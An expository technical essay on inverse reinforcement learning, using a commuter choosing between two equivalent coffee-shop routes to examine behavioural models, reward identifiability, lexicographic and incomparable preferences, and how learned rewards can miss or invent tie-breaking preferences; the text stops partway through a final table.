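# Whether a Reward Function Learned from Demonstrations Captures a Person's Tie-Breaking Preferences

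## Rewards, demonstrations and ties

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. A reward function is a rule that scores every step of behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score, while IRL starts with recorded behaviour and searches for a reward function that would account for it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had already been working on a closely related approach called dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at largely the same equations.

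Researchers want the reward function for different reasons. Some only want a machine that does the task as well as the demonstrator did. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for this purpose, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward matches the demonstrator's real motives, so long as it helps the machine to imitate. Others want to know the motives themselves, as in preference elicitation, an example Ramachandran and Amir mention in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For them, a reward function that produces good behaviour but gets the person's motives wrong has failed. The difference between these aims is clearest when a task can be done equally well in several ways and a person still keeps choosing one of them.

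### A choice between two routes

*Breaking the Tie* (Tripathi, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Colorado, describes a person who wants a coffee on the way to work. Two shops sell the same products at the same prices, on routes of the same length, but shop A plays loud music in the morning. The person wants a calm start to the day and goes to shop B, so this preference breaks the tie between otherwise equivalent options.

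Suppose that arriving at work with a coffee is worth 10 by either route, and that over ten working days a participant takes route B nine times and route A once. What values should a reward function give the two routes to describe this person?

### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has the following parts.

- A state $s$ is a situation that the person can be in. The commute has four: home, shop A, shop B and work.
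- An action $a$ is something the person can do in a state. At home the actions are "take A" and "take B"; at either shop the only action is "walk on".
- The transition function $\tau(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Nothing is uncertain on this commute, so every probability is 0 or 1.
- The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ attaches a number to each step. Let picking up a coffee pay 1 and reaching work pay 10.
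- The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. Here $\gamma = 0.9$.
- A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The participant's record suggests a policy with $\pi(\text{take B} \mid \text{home})$ somewhere near 0.9.

The return of a trajectory (one complete run through the task) is its total discounted reward:

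$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

On either route, the reward for coffee comes immediately and the reward for arrival comes one step later, so the return is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. When trajectories are random, the relevant quantity is the policy's expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G]$, which is the average return over trajectories.

The action value, or Q-value, is the expected return from taking a particular action now and following a given policy afterwards. If the person acts as well as possible afterwards, it satisfies

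$$Q^*(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s, a, s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s', a')\right].$$

An optimal policy gives positive probability only to actions with the highest Q-value in their state: $\pi^*(a \mid s) > 0$ only if $Q^*(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a')$. A tie is a decision at which two or more options have the same expected return under the task's reward. At home, "take A" and "take B" are tied because both have a Q-value of 10. Any mixture of optimal actions is also optimal, so always taking A, always taking B and the participant's nine-to-one split are all optimal policies. The task's reward gives no reason to expect one of them over another.

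### From demonstrations back to a reward

An IRL algorithm takes a set of demonstrations, $\mathcal{D} = \{\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n\}$, where each $\xi_i$ is a recorded trajectory of states and actions, and outputs a reward function. For the commuter, $\mathcal{D}$ holds ten trajectories, nine of which run from home through shop B to work. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual procedure, which is to write the reward function with adjustable parameters $w$ and then look for the parameters that best explain the observed behaviour. A second stage can train a policy that is optimal for the learned reward. For simplicity, theoretical work often assumes that the analyst knows the whole policy, with exact probabilities, whereas the commuter's ten trajectories give only a rough estimate of it.

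Much of the appeal of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) over simply copying a person's choices is the hope of carrying their preferences over to a changed situation. A copy of the commuter's behaviour follows the rule "usually take B", so it would still send the commuter to shop B if B started playing loud music and shop A stopped. A reward function with a positive value on quiet would send them to A. This depends on recovering the right reward function, and in general more than one fits the same demonstrations.

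### Three models of how people choose

Behaviour is evidence about a reward function only if the analyst assumes a behavioural model, which is a rule for how the reward function leads to behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms use one of three such models, and the commuter's ten days would be interpreted quite differently under each.

In the oldest model, the participant is optimal, so every action they choose has the highest available Q-value. The commuter used both routes, so both must be optimal and have the same Q-value. Under this model, the commuter therefore has no preference between the routes, even though they took the quiet one on nine days out of ten. An analyst could discard the one trip by route A as a slip, but that would mean giving up strict optimality.

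Boltzmann rationality makes room for slips. Ramachandran and Amir brought it into IRL, and it gives every action some probability, with more for actions of higher value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the behaviour approaches the optimal. If the participant's values were simply those of the task, 10 and 10, the model would predict an even split for every $\beta$. To produce nine to one, the values must differ:

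$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \exp\big(\beta\,(Q_B - Q_A)\big), \quad\text{so}\quad \beta\,(Q_B - Q_A) = \ln 9 \approx 2.2.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the quiet route is worth 2.2 more to this person than the loud one, on a commute whose task return is 10. With $\beta = 10$, it is worth only 0.22 more. The person leans toward the quiet route in both cases, but the size of the leaning depends on $\beta$, which the analyst has had to assume.

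Causal entropy maximisation was the most popular basis for IRL when Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed it. The assumption is that the participant maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied:

$$J^{\text{MCE}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t H(\pi(s_t))\Big].$$

Here $H$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out the choice probabilities are, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. The best policy has the same form as the Boltzmann one, with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$ and with a "soft" Q-value in place of the ordinary one:

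$$Q^{S}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^{S}(s',a')/\alpha\big)\right].$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and quiet is worth an extra 2.2 to the commuter. Taking B every day then scores 12.20, an even split scores 11.79, and the nine-to-one split scores 12.30, the highest score of any split. On this account, the trip by route A was part of the best plan rather than a mistake.

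Rawat and Rust note that it is not obvious why people should care about the entropy of their own choices. Skalse and Abate offer a defence based on people's limited ability. A traveller may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster journey with several changes, because one missed connection would ruin the faster plan, and the entropy bonus roughly captures this aversion to plans that leave no room for error. Economists interpret the choices differently. In dynamic discrete choice, the person always picks the best option, but the analyst can't see everything that makes it best, such as a friend waiting at shop A that day. If these hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type 1 extreme value distribution), the choice probabilities are identical to those of the entropy model. Even if the formula gives the right frequencies, it therefore can't be used to determine what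 happened on the day the commuter took route A.

On the commute as described so far, the Boltzmann and entropy models agree because neither shop offers any further choice. They disagree if two equally good paths lead to work from shop B but only one from shop A, and the participant places no value on quiet. The ordinary Q-values are still 10 and 10, so the Boltzmann model predicts an even split at home. But the soft value of reaching shop B is now higher by $\alpha \ln 2$, because shop B offers a choice of paths, and the entropy model predicts route B on about 65% of days whatever the value of $\alpha$. An analyst using the Boltzmann model would wrongly infer that a person who chose this way mildly preferred shop B. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very slightly wrong behavioural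 model can lead to a very wrong reward function.

The meaning of $\beta$ varies between papers. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023), $\beta$ is the inverse temperature in both noisy models. In Rawat and Rust, $\beta$ is the discount factor and $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, so a large $\sigma$ corresponds to a small inverse temperature.

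### Three rewards, and the trouble with "true"

The commuter's case involves three reward functions, and much confusion comes from letting them run together.

The task reward, $R$, defines success at the task, whoever performs it. It gives both routes 10. The participant's reward, $R_H$, is the one the participant is assumed to act on, and nobody observes it. It might give the routes 10 and 12.2, or it might give both 10 while the participant follows route B out of habit. The recovered reward, $\hat{R}$, is what an algorithm produces from the ten demonstrations, and it depends on the behavioural model as well as the data.

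Some authors use "true reward" for $R$ and others use it for $R_H$. In Skalse and Abate's work on partial identifiability, the true reward is the unknown function behind the demonstrator's behaviour, which is $R_H$. Tripathi, Cao and Hayes, in *Preference is a Tie-Breaker, A New Definition for Reinforcement Learning*, compare the human's reward with "the true reward for the task", which is $R$. Tripathi's thesis also uses $\hat{R}$ both for the internal reward that the demonstrator is optimising and for the estimate of that reward that IRL learns from the demonstrations.

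Whether a learned reward counts as a success can depend on which reward it was meant to recover. Suppose someone claims that an algorithm has recovered the commuter's "true reward". If they mean the task reward, $\hat{R}$ values the two routes equally and does not include the preference for quiet. If they mean the participant's reward, and the participant cares about quiet, $\hat{R}$ must value route B more highly.

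### Why a small leaning matters

Route preferences are one area where IRL is used at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a system that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Its recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world application of IRL.

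A robot or program that optimises a recovered reward will act on even a slight difference in reward between options. If $\hat{R}$ puts route B ahead by 0.01, the optimal policy takes route B every day. That probably suits someone who likes a quiet morning, but another commuter might have no preference and choose by tossing a fair coin. Over ten days there is a 75% chance that the tosses don't split five and five, in which case a Boltzmann model fitted to match the observed frequencies will assign a higher reward to the route taken more often. The program then sends this person the same way every morning despite their having no preference, and the mistake doesn't show in the task return, which is 10 by either route.

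## Deciding what counts as a tie-breaking preference

A commuter who likes quiet and one who tosses a coin can make the same choices for ten days. An analyst has to decide what would make a record of those choices evidence of a preference before fitting a reward function to it.

Tripathi and colleagues noticed that preference learning, despite decades of work, had no rigorous definition that separated a preference from the task. Their definition starts from the task reward. If one option has the highest expected return, the task determines the choice, and picking another option is a mistake. A preference can exist only where several options have the same expected return, because only then does the person have something left to decide. For example, going to shop B when shop A would serve equally well expresses a preference, but going to B because A has run out of coffee doesn't.

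Tripathi and colleagues also allow for near-ties. Few people would care whether they received a million dollars or a million and one, but a reward function that counts dollars ranks the larger sum higher. This is a perceived tie, meaning the returns differ but the participant treats the options as equal. To reconstruct the participant's reward, they apply the rule that preferences must break ties, so if someone picks an option that is worse under the task reward, that person's reward function must value it as highly as the best one. Comparing the two reward functions then gives three cases.

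- Identical: the participant agrees with the task reward.
- Admissible: the participant disagrees with it, but their policy still meets a baseline for success at the task.
- Inadmissible: the policy falls below the baseline, so a robot shouldn't adapt to it.

In her thesis, Tripathi illustrates the baseline by making the route past shop B longer. Someone who accepts a slight detour still sees the routes as equivalent, but at some length the choice becomes unreasonable, and Tripathi sets a risk threshold to mark that point. The three cases therefore sort participants by whether a robot can safely follow their choices, rather than by whether they have a preference. For example, a commuter who loves quiet enough to arrive an hour late has a very clear preference but is inadmissible.

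### Whether a different reward implies a preference

The thesis adds the condition that preference can exist only if $R \neq \hat{R}$. Tripathi reasons that if the participant valued one path over another, this would show up in their reward function. The thesis uses $\hat{R}$ in two ways, so the condition has two meanings.

Suppose first that it refers to the participant's reward, $R_H$. The commuter's two routes are already tied at 10 under the task reward, so the rule that preferences must break ties is satisfied if $R_H$ also gives both routes 10. But then the rewards are identical, and by the thesis's condition the commuter has no preference, even though Tripathi uses this commuter as an example of someone who has one. To keep the condition, $R_H$ must include the value of quiet and give the routes something like 10 and 12.2, so they are no longer tied for the participant. The analyst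 can avoid this confusion by always judging ties by the task reward and looking for the preference in the participant's reward.

If the condition refers to the recovered reward, it fails in both directions. When someone chooses between the routes by coin toss and the record comes out uneven, a Boltzmann fit makes $\hat{R}$ differ from $R$ even though the person has no preference. The strictly optimal model assigns the routes equal value even for the person who loves quiet.

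Even perfect knowledge of $R_H$ wouldn't make every difference meaningful. Suppose the commute has a third route, through a park with no coffee shop, with a task return of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The optimal advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the highest Q-value available in that state, so it is 0 for routes A and B and −1 for the park. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) considered using these advantages as a reward function. The new function gives no reward for coffee or for reaching work, so it looks quite unlike the original, but they prove that it has the same optimal policies. This is potential shaping, a change that moves reward between time steps and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A participant with this reward function would have no preference between A and B.

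A sounder condition is that $R_H$ must rank at least some policies differently from $R$. Inferring a preference from a difference in ranking requires a further assumption. Tripathi assumes that the participant knows the environment completely, so that any disagreement with the task reward comes from preference. Without this assumption, a commuter who wrongly believes that shop A is closed would look just like one who likes quiet.

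A tie-breaking preference can be defined more simply, without comparing reward functions, as a stable leaning towards one option in a tie or perceived tie. "Stable" means that the leaning would persist if the participant faced the decision many more times. This excludes a participant who decides by tossing a coin, even if the first ten tosses mostly favoured one option. The definition doesn't specify why the person leans that way, so a habit would satisfy it. Whether a habit belongs in a reward function is a separate question.

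### When a perceived tie hides a price

Suppose the detour to shop B lowers task return from 10 to 9.7, but the commuter still goes there on most days. On Tripathi's account, the commuter perceives the routes as equivalent and chooses B because it is quieter. But the commuter may know about the detour and think a quiet morning is worth it, in which case they perceive no tie. If quiet is worth 2.2 to them, $R_H$ is 11.9 for the route to B and 10 for the other, so they strictly prefer B.

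The preferred option yields $c$ less task reward than the alternative, here 0.3. The participant would become indifferent between the two if $c$ rose to $p$, here 2.2. We can't tell from choices at a single small value of $c$ whether a person overlooks the loss or knowingly accepts it. Pointing out the lost minutes would help, since this might change the person's mind if they had overlooked the loss but not if they had accepted it.

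Perceived ties also have an awkward logical property. Someone who can't be bothered about one dollar in a million will treat a million and one as equal to a million and two, and so on up to two million, which they certainly don't treat as equal to one million. In 1956 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce made the same point with about 400 cups of coffee, each a tiny fraction of a gram sweeter than the last. No one can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but people have firm opinions about the first and the last. Luce called this structure a semiorder. In a simple version, a person prefers $x$ to $y$ only if

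$$u(x) > u(y) + t,$$

where $u$ is the value of an option and $t$ is a threshold below which differences don't register.

This is a problem for the rule that $R_H$ must give equal value to options the participant treats as equal. Equality between numbers is transitive, so applying the rule to every neighbouring pair of amounts would give one million dollars the same value as two million. To describe perceived ties consistently, an analyst needs a threshold as well as a reward function.

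### Preference as comparison

Most research on preference learning doesn't use the idea of a tie. It defines preference comparatively, as favouring one option over another by any margin and for any reason. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that explains their answers. The usual assumption is that the answers depend on partial return, the total reward within each segment:

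$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(G(\sigma_2) - G(\sigma_1)\big)}.$$

Here $\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2$ means the person prefers segment $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$, and $G$ is the partial return. This is the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, applied to segments instead of actions. A tie-breaking preference is the special case in which the task reward contributes nothing to the difference in partial return.

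Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge the quality of decisions as well as the reward collected. They replace partial return with regret, which adds up how much expected return each action gives away compared with the best action available:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big),$$

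where $V^*(s)$ is the highest Q-value in state $s$. The segment with less regret is more likely to win. Imagine a task that charges 1 for every step until the person reaches a goal, and compare two steps towards the goal with two steps away from it. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the standard model treats them as tied. But the steps towards the goal have a regret of 0 and the steps away have a regret of 4: two for the steps themselves and two for retracing them. An analyst who looks for ties by comparing the rewards inside short segments will therefore find some that aren't ties, because the segments leave the person in better or worse positions.

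The choice between the partial-return and regret models makes no difference for whole commutes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the two coincide when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination added 50 to their score, hitting a sheep subtracted 50 and road surfaces carried small penalties. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. The prediction error (cross-entropy loss) was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial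 return and 0.57 for regret. Regret therefore predicted the answers better than partial return, though neither model did much better than guessing.

We can learn little about tie-breaking from the experiment, because participants were told to maximise the van's financial outcome. Any personal liking for a particular road would only have added noise. In the regret model, all optimal actions also have a regret of 0, so a person comparing two of them should choose each half the time. Choosing one of several optimal actions is therefore not evidence of preferring it, unless the analyst models the participant as having their own reward function, under which only one is optimal. Knox and colleagues also had their learned policies choose randomly among optimal actions during testing, which is sensible for measuring task performance but discards any way of breaking ties.

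### Indifferent or unable to decide

Participants in the van experiment could also answer "same" or "can't tell". Knox and colleagues counted "same" as half a vote for each segment and excluded "can't tell". Fifty people who find two segments equally good therefore have the same effect on the fit as fifty people with firm preferences who split evenly between the two.

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) gives definitions that separate these answers. The definitions start from a single relation, "at least as desirable as". A person strictly prefers B to A if B is at least as desirable as A but A is not at least as desirable as B. If each is at least as desirable as the other, the person is indifferent. If neither is at least as desirable as the other, the options are incomparable for that person. Fitting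 a single reward function rules out incomparability in advance, because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other.

Economists have long argued about completeness, the assumption that people can always compare options. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, trace the doubts back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of modern utility theory, and to Robert Aumann, who argued in 1962 that forcing people to decide when they can't choose violates their rationality. Drago and colleagues propose treating "incomparable" as an answer in its own right. When a person cares about several objectives, each option may be better on a different one, and the person's inability to choose then shows the analyst where the objectives conflict.

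Their model gives each answer a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. Suppose the commuter cares about speed and quiet, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be route A's advantage over B on each. The scores are:

- $(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$ for preferring A, and the negative of this for preferring B
- $a$ for indifference
- $k\,|\delta_1 - \delta_2|/\sqrt{2} + b$ for incomparability

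The constants $a$ and $b$ describe how readily the person gives each of the last two answers, and $k$ is their sensitivity to conflict. With $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $k = 1$, the most likely answer is indifference, at 48%, if the routes are equal on speed and quiet. If A is 3 better on speed and 3 worse on quiet, the probability of "incomparable" is 94%. A's advantages on speed and quiet add up to zero in both cases, so a model that only summed them would predict an even split each time.

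Demonstrations don't let a commuter express indecision, because they have to take some route to work. This limits what economists call revealed preference, or inferring what people want from what they choose. A trip by route B shows, at most, that the commuter didn't strictly prefer A that morning. They may have preferred B, been indifferent or been unable to decide. A small improvement to one route can help distinguish indifference from indecision. If a new crossing takes a minute off route A, an indifferent commuter should now prefer A. One who was torn between speed and quiet may remain torn, since B is still quieter. People who are torn may also settle on one route to avoid deciding every morning, and a single reward function would represent this as a strict preference.

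### Fitting a tie-breaker into one number

Suppose the commuter does rank the task strictly above quiet, so that quiet matters only when options tie on the task. Such an ordering is called lexicographic, because a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the corresponding learning problem as finding, among the policies that maximise a first reward, one that maximises a second.

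IRL usually produces only one reward function. In a finite task, it can still represent the tie-breaker if it takes the form $R + \varepsilon P$, where $P$ scores the options on quiet and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive weight. Let $g$ be the gap between the best and second-best task return of any deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), and let $\rho$ be the range of returns under $P$. Replacing an optimal policy with one that isn't optimal loses at least $g$ on the task and gains at most $\varepsilon\rho$ on quiet. If

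$$\varepsilon \rho < g,$$

the exchange is never worthwhile. Among the optimal policies $R$ is constant, so $P$ alone decides.

On the three-route commute, the task returns are 10 for A, 10 for B and 9 for the park, so the gap is 1. If their returns for quiet are 0, 3 and 4, the range is 4, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 1/4 = 0.25.

| $\varepsilon$ | Route A | Route B | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 10.6 | 9.8 |
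| 0.3 | 10 | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 14.5 | 15 |

With a weight of 0.2, the order is right. At 0.3, B is still the best route, but the park route ranks above A, even though it means going without coffee. At 1.5, the program sends the commuter through the park.

The safe weight depends on the task. If the city opens a fourth route with a task return of 9.95, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.0125. A reward function that broke ties correctly on the old map may therefore rank a route with a lower task return first on the new map. If two of the inferior policies had nearly equal task returns, ranking all the policies correctly would require an even smaller weight.

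Randomised policies cause a deeper problem. A plan that takes route B on 90% of days and the park on 10% has a task return of 9.9, so someone who puts the task first should prefer always taking route A. But with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the mixed plan scores 10.52 and A scores 10. Reducing $\varepsilon$ doesn't help, because for any positive $\varepsilon$, a small enough chance of the park reverses the order again. The function $R + \varepsilon P$ still identifies the best policy, which is to take B every day, but it can't rank every mixture correctly.

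No other single-number scale can do so either, as long as a mixture's value is the average of its parts' values. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains this with von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. If a person ranks B above A and A above the park, continuity requires some mixture of B and the park to be exactly as good as A. The lexicographic commuter has no such mixture, because any chance of the park makes it worse than A, and with no chance of the park it is simply B, which is better than A. The paper builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, which shows that dropping continuity but keeping the other axioms leads to a list of utilities compared in order.

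When task returns vary continuously, a single scale can't represent a tie-breaking preference, even without mixtures. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic example in 1954. Suppose that every task return between 9 and 10 is possible and that each comes in a loud version and a quiet one. A numerical scale would have to put the quiet version above the loud one at every return, leaving an interval between them. These intervals couldn't overlap, because a higher task return always ranks higher. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are fewer fractions than numbers between 9 and 10.

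This matters less if the analyst only wants good behaviour in one known environment. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough there, and that objectives which can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that optimal policies can exist even when no reward function expresses the person's preferences.

An alternative is to infer the ordered list directly. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, do this with a method called LORI, which they illustrate with medical decisions such as weighing a cancer treatment's effectiveness against its side effects. It works from pairwise choices, so an analyst would first have to turn the commuter's trips into a count of how often B beat A. The method also includes a threshold, much like Luce's. For each reward function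 $r_i$ on the list, the probability that $x$ is significantly better than $y$ is

$$P(x \succ_i y) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta_i\,(r_i(x) - r_i(y) - t_i)\big)},$$

where $\beta_i$ is the consistency of the person's choices and $t_i$ is their tolerance for small differences. If neither option is significantly better on the first reward, the second decides:

$$P(x \succ y) = P(x \succ_1 y) + P(x \equiv_1 y)\,P(x \succ_2 y),$$

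with $x \equiv_1 y$ meaning "not significantly different on the first reward".

Let the first reward be task return and the second be quiet, with $\beta = 3$ and $t = 1$ for both. When the detour to shop B lowers task return by 0.3, the model predicts a preference for B 89% of the time, close to the commuter's nine days in ten. When the detour lowers it by 3, the figure falls below 1%. Hüyük and colleagues assume only that the method finds the ordered list that fits best, not that any list represents a person exactly, so a good fit doesn't prove that the commuter puts the task first. Someone who trades task return against quiet might also accept the short detour and refuse the long one, but if shop B became quiet enough, they would find even the long detour worthwhile. In LORI's model, the chance of choosing B with the long detour stays below 1% however quiet the shop is.

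## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal

Ten mornings are a small sample, and more data would resolve some doubts about the commuter. Other doubts would remain even after ten thousand mornings, because different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour. A feature of a reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would settle it. To find out which features are identifiable, we can consider an analyst who has watched the commuter long enough to know the exact probability of every choice, in one city whose streets never change.

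Skalse and colleagues put two reward functions in the same group if a participant acting on either would produce the same data. With unlimited data, an IRL algorithm can find the right group but has no basis for choosing a reward function within it. This is harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same answer to the analyst's question. Here, the analyst wants to know which of two tied options the participant values more.

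### Changing a reward without changing behaviour

The first change that can go unnoticed is potential shaping. It starts from a potential function $\Phi$, which attaches a number to each state (0 for a state where the task ends, such as work), and turns a reward function $R$ into

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Entering a state $s'$ with potential $\Phi(s')$ adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts $\Phi(s')$. The two amounts cancel because the subtraction is discounted by one more factor of $\gamma$. Suppose shop B has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0.

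| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to shop A | 1 | 1 |
| Shop A to work | 10 | 10 |
| Home to shop B | 1 | 10 |
| Shop B to work | 10 | 0 |
| Return by route A | 10 | 10 |
| Return by route B | 10 | 10 |

The routes are still tied, even though the first step gives a reward of 10 for shop B and 1 for shop A. An analyst who looked only at that step might conclude that the participant loves shop B, but the routes should be compared by their Q-values, which include what happens afterwards. Shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so it can't create or hide a preference between two routes, which is a difference in Q-values at one decision. For example, giving home a potential of 3 would lower both returns from 10 to 7.

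Redistribution over successor states changes the rewards for different outcomes of the same action but keeps their average. Suppose shop B has a queue on half of all mornings. One commuter gets a reward of 1 for reaching the shop whether or not there is a queue, and another gets 3 when there is no queue and −1 when there is. The expected reward is 1 for both, so they behave identically under all three standard behavioural models.

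Outcomes that never happen don't affect the average, so their rewards can be anything. On the original commute, "take B" never leads to shop A, and a learned reward function could attach −1,000 to that outcome without affecting behaviour. That reward would matter if roadworks diverted people from one route to the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when an action's transition probabilities change, a reward function that fitted the old environment perfectly may give that action any expected reward. An analyst can remove this particular freedom by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action.

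An optimality-preserving transformation is much looser. It keeps the set of best actions in each state and may change everything else. Formally, $R'$ qualifies if there is a function $\Psi$ such that, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under $R$. The function $\Psi$ is the value function of the new reward. Optimal actions achieve the full value, and all others fall short by any amount. On the three-route commute, where A and B return 10 and the park returns 9, a new reward function with returns of 10, 10 and −500 would qualify. So would one with 3, 3 and 2.99. Returns of 10, 10.01 and 9 would not, because A would no longer be optimal.

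### What each behavioural model determines

If the participant always acts optimally and takes every optimal action some of the time, their policy determines the reward function up to optimality-preserving transformations (Theorem 3.2 of Skalse and colleagues). The analyst learns which actions are best, but not how much better they are than the alternatives.

If the participant is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, and the analyst knows $\beta$, the policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution (Theorem 3.3). An optimal policy is compatible with a far larger set of reward functions, so a noisy participant reveals more than a perfect one. For example, an optimal commuter avoids the park whether it is slightly worse or dreadful, but a noisy commuter sometimes goes there, and the analyst can infer how much worse it is from how often they go.

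Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. An algorithm that correctly assumes either noisy model will therefore recover the participant's whole ranking of policies, including whether "always take B" comes above "always take A". An algorithm that assumes the optimality model may not, since two reward functions can have the same optimal policies and rank all the others differently. The advantage of the noisy models depends on people's mistakes having the assumed form, and errors in that assumption need separate treatment.

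### Places the participant never goes

These two theorems assume the analyst knows what the participant would do in every state, but demonstrations cover only the states the participant visits. Suppose the park has a fork, with one path past a lake and an equally long one past a playground. Someone who would always walk past the lake has a tie-breaking preference there, but demonstrations that never reach the fork don't show it.

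An optimal commuter never enters the park, so their trips contain no information about the lake. Theorem 3.6 of Skalse and colleagues describes what such demonstrations leave undetermined. The reward function must make the participant's choices optimal in the visited states. It can take any values elsewhere, as long as it doesn't make an unused route out of the visited states attractive. For example, the walk from the park to work could have a reward of 1,000, provided that the reward for entering the park is below −890. The route's return would then be less than $-890 + 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 10$, and the commuter would still avoid it.

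The noisy models give every action some probability, so the participant eventually reaches every reachable state, and the demonstrations additionally leave open only the rewards for unreachable transitions (Theorem 3.4). The preference for the lake is therefore identifiable in theory, but nobody is likely to observe it on this commute. With $\beta = 10$ and the park returning 1 less than the other two routes, a Boltzmann-rational commuter goes through the park about once in 44,000 mornings, or once in 120 years of daily commuting.

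### Working backwards from choice probabilities

In the entropy model, an analyst can calculate the possible reward functions directly. Let $\beta = 1$, and let the reward $r(s,a)$ depend only on the state and the action. Write $v(s)$ for the soft value of a state, $v(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$. The choice rule gives

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - v(s),$$

and the soft Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

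$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

Substituting the second equation into the first and rearranging,

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

The analyst knows $\pi$ from the data but doesn't know $v$. It turns out that any $v$ will do. Choose whatever numbers you like for $v$, calculate $r$ from the formula, and set $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. Since the choice probabilities in each state add up to 1,

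$$\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a) = v(s) + \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s).$$

The chosen numbers are therefore the soft values for this reward function, and a participant acting on it would make each choice with the observed probability. The formula is again potential shaping, applied to the reward function $\log \pi$ with $\Phi = -v$.

In one example, a commuter is known to choose B with probability 0.9. Work ends the task, so its value is 0, and the analyst can choose any values for home and the two shops. Four sets of these values give the following rewards.

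| | All values 0 | Likes shop B | Likes the walk from B | Dislikes shop A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to shop A | −2.30 | 1 | 1 | −1.20 |
| Home to shop B | −0.11 | 3.20 | 1 | 1 |
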